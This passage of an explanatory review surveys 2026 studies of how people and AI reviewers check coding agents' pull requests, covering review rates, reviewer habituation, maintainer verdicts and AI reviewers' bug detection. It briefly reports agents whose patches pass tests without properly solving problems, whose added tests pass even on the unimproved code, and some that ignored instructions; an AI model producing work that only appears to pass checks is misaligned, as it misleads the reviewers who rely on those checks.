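Human review rates varied widely by agent. In the later sample, people had reviewed 79.5% of Copilot's changes, but 32% of Codex's and 32% of Devin's. Account types may explain some of the difference. Copilot has its own account, so the person who launches it can count as someone other than the author, whereas the person who launches Codex is the author on record. But Devin also has its own account, so this can't be the whole explanation.

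### What a missing review record shows

An agent's pull request that was merged without a comment or an approval may still have been reviewed. Apart from any reading by the developer who opened it, a colleague may have read it and merged it without commenting, or gone through it with the developer in person. It is also possible that nobody else read it. Duma and colleagues say they had no empirical basis for telling silent review from no review.

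The empty record does show that nobody left a question, an objection or a reason where others can find it. If someone discovers the invoice fault six months later, the team can't tell whether Ben considered invoices and judged them safe or never thought of them.

Timing can sometimes show that code was merged without review. If 2,000 new lines are merged one minute after the pull request opens, nobody read them in the pull request, though someone may have read them earlier. Timing can also reveal approvals given without a full reading, and Reviewsaur counted 509 that arrived faster than anyone could have read the diff.

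People who read code without commenting make the measured rate of unread code too high, while reflex approvals and instructions to agents make it too low. Nobody knows how large either error is. Comparing agent-written code with human-written code is safer only if silent reading is equally common for both, and it may not be. A developer who has spent half an hour watching an agent work and correcting it may see no reason to repeat the corrections in the pull request.

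### Do reviewers become less careful?

Agents' code could also get more reviews, each less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how individual reviewers changed with experience. It covered the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months ending in July 2025. The study ordered the reviews by how many the reviewer had done before and divided them into deciles.

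A review on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or just comment. The approval rate was 27.9% in the earliest decile and 42.4% in the latest, though it dipped several times in between. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Frequent reviewers have more influence on the deciles. Comparing each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones avoids this and gives a smaller rise, from 30.5% to 36.6% for the average reviewer. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

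To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was ten percentage points higher. The gap was wider in July, but that month's approval rate for people's changes comes from only 207 reviews.

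Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. A reviewer who has approved many agent changes without trouble starts to inspect them less and approve them by reflex. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Those whose rates rose by more than ten points wrote about half an inline comment less per review, while those with stable rates wrote no fewer than before. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had come to trust agents for good reason, they would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before.

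Comments measure the problems that a reviewer found and bothered to report, not how carefully the reviewer inspected the code. If the agents got better during 2025, when all four of the main ones in the study received updates, an equally careful reviewer would have found less to criticise. We would then see more approvals and fewer comments from the same people, and no such change for human code. The data fit that pattern, so we can't use the comments or the comparison with human pull requests to distinguish habituation from justified trust. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of agents' code.

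Two other findings are evidence against the idea that agents simply improved. Agents' changes didn't get smaller over the period, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, as Ana's one-line change showed.

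Experienced reviewers may also approve more often because the pull requests they review are better. Some of them probably launched the agents themselves, and the study doesn't separate them from the others. Someone who has launched an agent fifty times knows which tasks it handles well and how to describe them, so their later pull requests may deserve approval more often even if the agent hasn't changed.

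Reviewers may also have run short of time. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing queue. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes a similar backlog at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, which had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. He writes that he used to feel the project owed every contributor a review, because opening a pull request took real effort. The project now matches its review effort to the effort the contributor put in. Reviewers who do this deliberately spend less time on some changes, rather than growing careless without noticing.

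Agarwal and colleagues offer a theory that separates these explanations. They used language models to label passages in a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review from 2025 and 2026. They then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a causal model with 26 factors and 67 links between them. In the model, a larger volume of code makes reviewers read less deeply, both directly and by reducing their motivation. Polished-looking code has a similar effect because it makes them less wary. Distrust of AI code has the opposite effect, making reviewers read more slowly and find more problems. The model also includes a feedback loop: people who review superficially get less practice, which in turn makes them worse at reviewing and more likely to miss problems in later reviews.

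The theory organises what practitioners believe and is presented as something to test. Its sources include vendors and vocal early adopters, and some of the material may be AI-generated. The distinctions it draws still matter when a team chooses a remedy. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent changes. This could help against habituation, but if the problem is workload, the team still has the same number of changes to review.

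These reviewers approved more and wrote less, but we don't know whether they let more faults through. Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from further counting, by planting known faults in agents' changes and checking whether reviewers miss more of them as they gain experience. The reviewers' behaviour is compatible with the rising review rates that Agarwal and colleagues found, since a project can review more of its agents' changes while giving each one less attention.

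### Inside companies

All of these studies depend on public review records. For private code, the evidence is mostly surveys and reports from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams that use the company's analytics platform. It reports that 31% more pull requests are merging without any review. The share of pull requests that go unreviewed could still have fallen if the total grew faster. For example, if a company went from 100 unreviewed pull requests out of 1,000 to 131 out of 1,500, the share would have fallen from 10% to 8.7%. The 31% figure also isn't limited to code that agents wrote.

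In November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. This is much higher than the public records suggest. Companies may well be stricter than volunteer projects, but respondents may also overstate how careful their workplace is.

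According to Kerner, 58% of the same respondents said they understand the intent of the code they review but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, though the survey's sponsor has an interest in that finding because it sells a product meant to relieve the bottleneck.

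LeadDev found earlier in 2026 that 57% of organisations require manual review of all AI-generated code, but that figure doesn't measure whether people follow the rule. In a 2026 survey of over 1,100 professional developers by Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, only 48% said they always verify AI code before committing it. The person using the AI does this check before any colleague sees the change. If that person skips it and the colleague reads only for intent, nobody may have examined the details, even though the company can truthfully say that a person reviewed the code.

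Few companies could tell from their own records whether merging agent-written code without a human reading it does any harm. Only 22% of respondents in LeadDev's November survey said their organisations track the defects that reach production.

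## What do human reviewers object to in agent-written code that passes its tests?

Researchers can find out what human review adds to testing by asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge agent-written changes that passed their tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with agents from mid-2024 to September 2025.

### Maintainers' verdicts

METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 agent-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 issues (reported faults and requests) from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and an automated grader runs tests on its patch. Two of the maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing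 tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so part of any verdict is one reviewer's taste. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. After the adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share of tasks on which agents passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If T is the average share of tasks on which agents passed the tests, and M is the share on which the maintainers would have merged the result, then:

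- without the adjustment: T − M = 34.9
- with the adjustment: T − (M ÷ 0.68) = 24.2

About 58% of the agent patches passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all agent patches. That is roughly 40% of the agent patches that passed (23 ÷ 58), compared with 68% of the human patches, all of which also passed.

The refusals were about more than finishing touches. METR also counted patches that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their scores from the grader.

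The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some didn't solve the problem or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. With so few reviewers, it's hard to tell how much of the variation between projects comes from the projects themselves and how much from the reviewers.

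### What reviewers point to outside the diff

Some objections require knowledge of code that the change doesn't touch. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers mention such code. The study covers pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026, so it includes much newer agents than METR's. A program extracted the names of files, functions and other items from reviewers' comments on particular lines, looked up each name in the repository as it stood before the change, and checked whether the item was outside the files the pull request changed.

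Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. For example, a reviewer's whole comment on an agent's edit to a note-taking program was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of the comments matched by chance.

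The true share is probably higher than 6.5%. Language models checked a sample of 600 comments, and people checked part of it. In that sample, about 82% of the program's hits on agents' pull requests were correct, but it found only 59% of the real references. Correcting for both errors gives about 9% (6.5 × 0.82 ÷ 0.59), which still leaves out reviewers who write "we already have something for this" without naming it.

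Farrag describes three things a reviewer may be pointing to: an existing function the author could have used instead of writing a new one, a module that sets the pattern for the change, or a file that shows where the new code should go. The study didn't count them separately, but they show why someone who knows the rest of the system sees faults that aren't visible in the diff. That person can tell when a new function duplicates an existing one, when a change breaks an assumption that other code relies on, or when code that works belongs elsewhere in the project.

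People's pull requests get such comments too. The comments were more common in larger repositories, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.40 for agents and 1.41 for people for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. More detailed comparisons gave mixed results, and Farrag found no robust difference. But 53% of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that a developer had opened under their own account, and that developer may have told the agent about code it would otherwise have missed.

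Farrag also expected project members to name outside code more often than other reviewers, but they didn't. Membership is a crude measure of knowledge, since a member may never have worked on the relevant files. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer doesn't need years on a project to make these comments. Anyone, including an agent, can find an existing function by searching the code.

### A change that passes every test

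Suppose customers with hundreds of orders complain that their order history loads slowly in Ana's shop. Ana gives the complaint to an agent. The agent changes the function that fetches a customer's orders to cache each result for ten minutes, so only the first visit is slow. It adds a test that loads the page twice and checks that the second load doesn't query the database. This test and all the existing ones pass.

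Ben refuses to merge the change because the returns page calls the same function to decide which orders the shop can still refund. After a refund, the order would still show as refundable for up to ten minutes, and the customer could claim the money twice. The existing tests miss this because each one starts with nothing stored and refunds an order only once. Ben also has three other objections.

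| Ben's objection | What he has to know | Where the agent could have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer could get two refunds | The returns page needs an up-to-date list | In the code, by checking what else calls the function |
| The change duplicates existing code | The shop has a module that stores results and discards them when an order changes | In the code, by searching for it |
| The storage is in the wrong place | The team lets individual pages store results, but never the functions they share | In the code, by noticing a pattern that nobody has written down |
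| The work is unnecessary | The shop will replace its order system next month | Nowhere, because the team agreed this in a meeting |

Once Ben has explained the double refund, the team can write a test for it. Tests can't cover the other three objections, because those objections aren't about whether the program works.

### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

Unlike Ben, many real reviewers don't give their reasons. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 unmerged pull requests from AIDev's curated subset, spread across the five agents, and classified by hand the 562 that were still accessible. The agents date from late 2024 to mid-2025. The percentages below are shares of the 562.

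| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No person meaningfully engaged with it | 228 | 41% |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 | 25% |
| Automated checks failed | 99 | 18% |
| The project didn't want it, or it was unsuitable | 46 | 8% |
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 34 | 6% |
| The agent ignored instructions, or there were licence concerns | 13 | 2% |

Only the 34 pull requests with wrong or incomplete code, 6% of the total, clearly failed because a person found the code inadequate. Duplicate and abandoned pull requests may contain good code. The 46 unwanted or unsuitable ones include features that didn't fit the project's goals and set-up tests that nobody meant to merge. One reviewer in this group complained about a pull request's size: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs."

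The classification has no category for code that works but is badly built, although the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR often rejected them for that reason. METR required a verdict and a reason for every patch, whereas a GitHub maintainer who dislikes the structure of a change can close it without comment, leave it open until it expires, or ask for a revision and then merge it.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude abandoned pull requests by using only those with at least one human comment, from projects with 500 or more stars. Of 353 rejections, they attributed 126 (35.7%) to clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) had causes in the project's workflow, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible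 reason, even though someone had commented on each.

In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback. Seven reasons for rejection occurred only for agents' work, including excessive size and a lack of confidence in AI-written code, which is an objection to the author rather than to any particular line. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at bug fixes. In 23 cases, the agent or its provider had failed, for example because the user had reached a usage limit. According to a summary in *VeeReview* (2026), inactivity was the most common reason in that sample of 306, at 17.3%, while failed checks accounted for 6.9%. Agents seldom abandoned pull requests after feedback, and *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a rate of 3.8%.

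Counting rejections also misses every objection that the agent or a reviewer resolved before merging. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged pull requests and found that 56 (15.4%) had needed feedback or commits from a reviewer. These interventions mostly concerned missing tests, the set-up of automated checks or the project's conventions, rather than the main function of the code. Farrag cites a study with a similar result, in which Claude Code's pull requests needed revision mainly for bug fixes, documentation and project-specific standards. Most of the rejections with a stated reason in that study concerned the project's context.

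Reviewers intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but in one of Codex's 167. Peralta and colleagues think much of this difference reflects the projects, since some have stricter checks and usually revise changes in public. Codex's users tend to revise changes privately first, so its low figure doesn't show that its code almost never gave anyone reason to object.

### After the merge

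If reviewers let through a lot of bad agent code, some of it should cause trouble later. Kraishan followed agents' changes for 90 days after merging and compared them with people's. The study covers 33,596 pull requests from agents and 4,027 from people, from December 2024 to July 2025.

Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain security smells, patterns that often indicate a flaw but don't prove one. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript and found at least one smell in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, an odds ratio of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85). The clearest difference was in passwords and other credentials written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Claude Code was an exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests.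 But its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was far more code in which a smell could appear.

This is good evidence that agents of early 2025 were less likely than people to leave a password in the code, but it has little bearing on the flaws that reviewers struggle with most. The search covered patterns visible in a line or two, such as calls to dangerous functions, and reviewers of Chromium OS were already good at spotting those. It couldn't detect code that lets the wrong customer open an invoice, because such code looks normal unless you know who should have access.

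Revert rates varied more between agents than between agents and people. Kraishan found that 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests were reverted within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

These figures are approximate. Kraishan looked for commits with a revert-like message that touched the file the pull request had changed most. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without a revert-like message, and it can count reverts of someone else's change to the same file. The human and agent pull requests also came from partly different repositories. The human ones are from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but agents had only 9,750 pull requests there. The revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756 merged pull requests,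 so at least 8,000 of those must be from other repositories. If those repositories are smaller or less active, their files would collect fewer reverts regardless of who wrote the code.

Kraishan measured churn by counting the later commits to the most-changed file and dividing them by the size of the original change. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But dividing by size makes large changes look better. Five later commits give a churn of 1 per 100 lines after a 500-line change, but 10 after a 50-line change. Without the division, Claude Code's files had only slightly less follow-up activity than people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code: How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict* also deals with the effect of measurement choices on results.

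Kraishan concludes that the maintenance burden many people feared hadn't appeared within 90 days in these projects. The agents may have written conservative code, or their users may have given them small, well-defined tasks. Neither explanation contradicts METR's results. A duplicated function rarely makes anyone revert a change, and it may take much longer than 90 days for someone to update one copy and forget the other. People also revert a change only if they notice its faults. Codex had the lowest revert rate, but only 5.4% of its pull requests had any review record, and maintainers who don't read code when it arrives may not read it closely afterwards.

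*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested whether agent-written code that maintainers had merged worked as described. Of 30 changes meant to make software faster, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine had no significant effect or made things slower. In 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. Nearly half of the fixes changed how the program behaved on inputs their tests didn't cover.

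Reviewers let smaller problems through as well. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of agents' refactorings. Many of the merged refactorings introduced new code-quality warnings from Pylint, though they often removed old ones too. Some added code that a security scanner flagged, with no visible discussion. Some of these warnings were probably false alarms or too minor to matter, but it's unclear from the record whether anyone had considered them.

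### Which objections newer agents have made rarer

METR's comparison of five models best shows how objections changed up to September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to code that passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5, released a little earlier, was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

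Outright failures therefore became rarer before poor quality did. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model would complete successfully half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimate was 31 minutes based on the tests and 6 based on the maintainers' judgments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 50 and 8. METR is confident that tests greatly overstate the length, but considers the data too noisy to say whether the maintainer-based figure is growing more slowly than the test-based one. The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from METR's data that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Data on five models from different product tiers can't support that conclusion, and the post itself says that nobody had measured later models as carefully.

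METR's *Notes* page, whose list of studies runs to 16 November 2026, still shows no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and defined what they would merge. Their criteria cover correctness, test quality, style, the codebase's standards and whether the change stays in scope.

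Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Both had scored between 53% and 55% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that, in the earlier version, a solution that violates any blocking criterion gets zero and the others get a weighted score. The scores therefore aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. For example, a model could reach 45.5% by clearing the blocking criteria on 65% of tasks and averaging 70% on those. The results also can't be compared with METR's 40%, but they show that the strongest agents at the time still fell well short of what maintainers asked for on large tasks.

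Cognition doesn't break the scores down by type of objection. Based on its experience with Devin, it says models still struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. These are the kinds of problem Ben had with the order history.

Some of these objections should become rarer as agents get better at exploring a codebase. A more thorough agent would have found the existing storage module and the returns page. Farrag cites a study of one Python project in which agents often ignored chances to reuse existing code, so there is room for improvement, but there is no measured trend yet. Farrag also compared projects with and without a guidance file for the agent. In both groups, comments about outside code were more common in larger repositories, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the files made a difference.

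Other objections depend on information the agent never received. OpenAI, in an analysis of coding benchmarks, points out that people wrote issues and pull requests for one another, often over long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. An issue may therefore leave out what they settled elsewhere, and a solution can follow it faithfully and still not be what the project wants. Some of the unwanted features Ehsani describes are cases of this kind. In METR's study, the agents couldn't ask the maintainers questions or respond to their objections, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining quality problems.

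A stronger model still can't work out from the shop's code that the team will replace the order system next month. Ana has to mention it, or the agent has to ask. If Ana missed the meeting, only Ben can stop the change.

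## Can an AI reviewer find the defects a human reviewer would?

An AI reviewer has no access to a meeting nobody wrote down, but it can search the shop's code for the returns page and the existing storage module. In the largest 2026 test on known bugs, the best model found about 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had let through. The test covered only bugs, which are a small part of what human reviewers write about, and it didn't count false alarms.

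### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer sends the diff to a model once and posts the reply, but current products do more. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for a GitHub review service, describes roughly these steps, shown here with Ana's fix to the free-delivery rule.

1. **Gathering context.** A review starts when someone opens a pull request, pushes new code or asks for one. The agents receive the diff, can read the rest of the code, and follow any review instructions the team has written. For Ana's change, they might search for other code that mentions delivery.
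2. **Searching in parallel.** Several agents examine the change at once, each looking for a different class of problem. One of them might discover that the invoicing code has its own copy of the rule.
3. **Testing each finding.** A further step checks every suspected bug against what the code actually does, to remove false alarms. Here it could follow an order of exactly 50 euros through the basket and the invoice.
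4. **Ranking.** The system removes duplicates and labels each finding as a bug to fix before merging, a minor issue, or a bug that was there before the change.
5. **Posting.** The findings appear as comments on the relevant lines, with a summary. They neither approve the change nor block it.

By default, the service looks for bugs that would break the running program and ignores formatting and missing tests, though a team can change this. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, works similarly. Seven of its 11 stages look for problems in areas such as locking, memory handling and security. The other four merge duplicates, weigh each concern against reasons for dismissing it, check what remains and write an email to the developers.

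Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, analysed where review agents built on six leading models failed. The agents missed bugs at every step, but most often by misjudging code in a file they had already opened. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. They spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code.

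Parallel reviews are also an expensive way to find more bugs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, combining five independent reviews raised the share of bugs found by 4.7 percentage points at more than five times the cost. Asking a single agent to report more findings and rank them raised it by 5.3 points at about the original cost.

### Which suggestions developers adopt

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. The conversations date from 2022 to November 2025, and each is about specific lines of code. AI reviewers started 155,397 of them and people started 123,393. A language model sorted the opening comments into the subject categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft.

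More than 95% of the AI comments either suggested improvements to working code or pointed out defects. About half of the human comments (49–55%) also suggested improvements, but people asked far more questions. They asked for an explanation of the code or its purpose in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agents' code. Another 4–6% of human comments shared knowledge, such as by pointing to an existing file to use as a model. When an AI started a conversation, it ended with the AI's first comment 85–87% of the time. When people reviewed human-written code, about half of the conversations continued past the first comment.

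Zhong and colleagues then looked at explicit suggestions, in which the reviewer supplies replacement code that the author can commit directly. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit brought the line closer to the suggestion than to the original code, and the change was still there when the pull request merged. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. The comparison is different for the total number of suggestions adopted.

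| Subject | From people | Adopted | From AI | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 616 | 53.7%, about 330 | 33,019 | 16.7%, about 5,500 |
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2%, about 11,900 | 53,501 | 16.8%, about 9,000 |
| All subjects | 25,673 | 56.5%, about 14,500 | 88,011 | 16.6%, about 14,600 |

AI reviewers made 54 times as many defect suggestions as people did. Developers adopted them at 0.31 times the rate for human suggestions, so AI reviewers still produced about 17 times as many adopted defect suggestions (54 × 0.31). Developers did not adopt about 27,500 of the AI defect suggestions, five for each one they adopted. People made fewer suggestions than AI for improving working code, but developers adopted more of the human suggestions in total.

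But explicit suggestions are only part of human feedback. They appeared in 57% of conversations that AI reviewers started and 21% of those that people started. When Ben points out that the invoice still charges for delivery, he leaves the fix to Ana, so his comment isn't among the 616.

We can make a rough estimate that includes such comments. About 40% of AI comments concerned defects, and 24.5% of the AI's conversations about human-written code led to a related change after the first round. The figure for people reviewing human-written code was 47.6%. Suppose 14% of those human comments concerned defects, as at Microsoft, and that defect comments led to changes as often as other comments did. Then the number of defect comments that led to changes would be:

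- AI: 154,469 conversations × 0.40 × 0.245 ≈ 15,100
- people: 116,874 conversations × 0.14 × 0.476 ≈ 7,800

On this estimate, AI reviewers still contributed more, but the ratio falls from 17 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

Adoption also doesn't show whether a suggestion was correct, because developers can accept a bad fix or ignore a good one. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that nobody adopted and found that 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code. In 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real defect. Another 16.4% were unnecessary. The sample included only suggestions that someone had answered, so we don't know why developers ignored the rest. Suggestions on pull requests that never merged also count as rejected, however good they were.

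Adopted AI suggestions made code slightly longer and more complex than human ones did, adding an average of 0.24 lines compared with 0.09. This may be because 38% of AI suggestions were about defects, compared with only 2% of human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a check.

All these results describe AI reviewers from 2025 or earlier, and GitHub's records don't show which version of a reviewer wrote a comment. The results are also almost entirely about human-written code, which was the subject of 99% of the AI's conversations.

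### Merge rates after AI-only review

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found an identifiable AI review on only 8.8% of agent pull requests (248,641 of 2.83 million) in data from January 2024 to April 2026. On 208,145 of these pull requests, a review came from the same product that wrote the code.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev data from 2025 to compare the outcomes of agent pull requests after AI and human comments. Projects merged 127 of the 281 pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented (45.2%), and 804 of the 1,176 on which only people had (68.4%). The study concludes that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people.

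A merge rate is a strange measure of a reviewer, because one who finds serious faults should lower it. Selection could also explain the gap. AI reviewers often comment automatically, while people tend to comment on changes that interest them. If nobody wants a change, it may collect only AI comments before someone closes it, whatever those comments say. Ehsani and colleagues found that a lack of human engagement was the main reason for 41% of unmerged agent pull requests. The published counts allow three partial checks:

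- **Undecided pull requests.** Leaving out those still open gives merge rates of 56% for AI-only review (127 ÷ 225) and 76% for human-only review (804 ÷ 1,058). Most of the gap remains.
- **Security scanners.** The study counted GitHub's security scanner as an AI reviewer, and it had commented on 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects closed without merging. Removing those 36 and keeping every merged one gives at most 52% (127 ÷ 245), which is still well below 68%.
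- **Mixed reviews.** When both people and AI reviewers had commented, projects merged 632 of 999 pull requests (63%), close to the rate for people alone.

The last check is the most informative, because if AI comments themselves had stopped changes from merging, mixed reviews should have done much worse than human-only ones. They didn't, and the low merge rate instead goes with the absence of human reviewers. People may ignore changes they don't want, or human comments may help authors get their changes accepted. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't control for the project, the agent or the size of the change, so we can't separate these explanations using their data. They also looked only at comments on particular lines, so their 281 pull requests are a small part of the 7,625 that Duma and colleagues classed as reviewed only by AI.

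Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments contributed to the closures. In 60% of the 98 closed pull requests, at most 30% of the AI comments contained words associated with important problems, such as crashes or security flaws. But they didn't examine the 127 merged pull requests in the same way, and those may have had as many trivial comments.

Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, did compare merged and unmerged changes. They studied 7,416 comments by 29 bots on 4,532 agent pull requests, also from AIDev, and had GPT-5.1 score each comment for relevance, clarity and conciseness. Pull requests with more relevant comments were merged slightly less often (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no relationship). Those with more bot comments took longer to merge (0.19), and their comments were less relevant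 on average (−0.20). These correlations are weak, and large changes may attract more comments and take longer to merge anyway. Neither study shows whether the bots found the bugs.

### Tests on known bugs

Yang and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether agents could find bugs in 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a known bug. A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and someone had reported it afterwards in the other half. The agents weren't told that there was a bug, and a detection counted only if the bug was among the five findings the agent ranked as most severe. The table shows five of the ten models tested.

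| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs that reviewers had missed | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

Averaged over both halves, the best result rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in about five months. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures may understate what current AI reviewers can find.

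The 79.6% figure is the closest measure of whether an AI reviewer finds what a human reviewer would, but it covers only about a tenth of the human comment threads sampled. Yang and colleagues started with 8,639 threads and kept the 865 that reported a genuine bug. They removed remarks about style, naming, tests and structure, and concerns that the code's author had cleared up or declined.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%. The first figure is 50% because the study chose half of its bugs from those that human reviewers had caught. The combined figure adds the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 caught (50 + 0.5 × 64.2). A different mix of bugs would change both figures even if nobody reviewed any better or worse, so neither measures how well people review code. For a fair comparison, new human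 reviewers would have to read the same pull requests without knowing about the bugs.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes from two large private repositories. In those repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but this explained only a fifth of the drop in performance. Unfamiliar company code is probably harder to judge, and the models may have seen some of the public projects' later fixes in training. A company can therefore expect worse results than those in the table.

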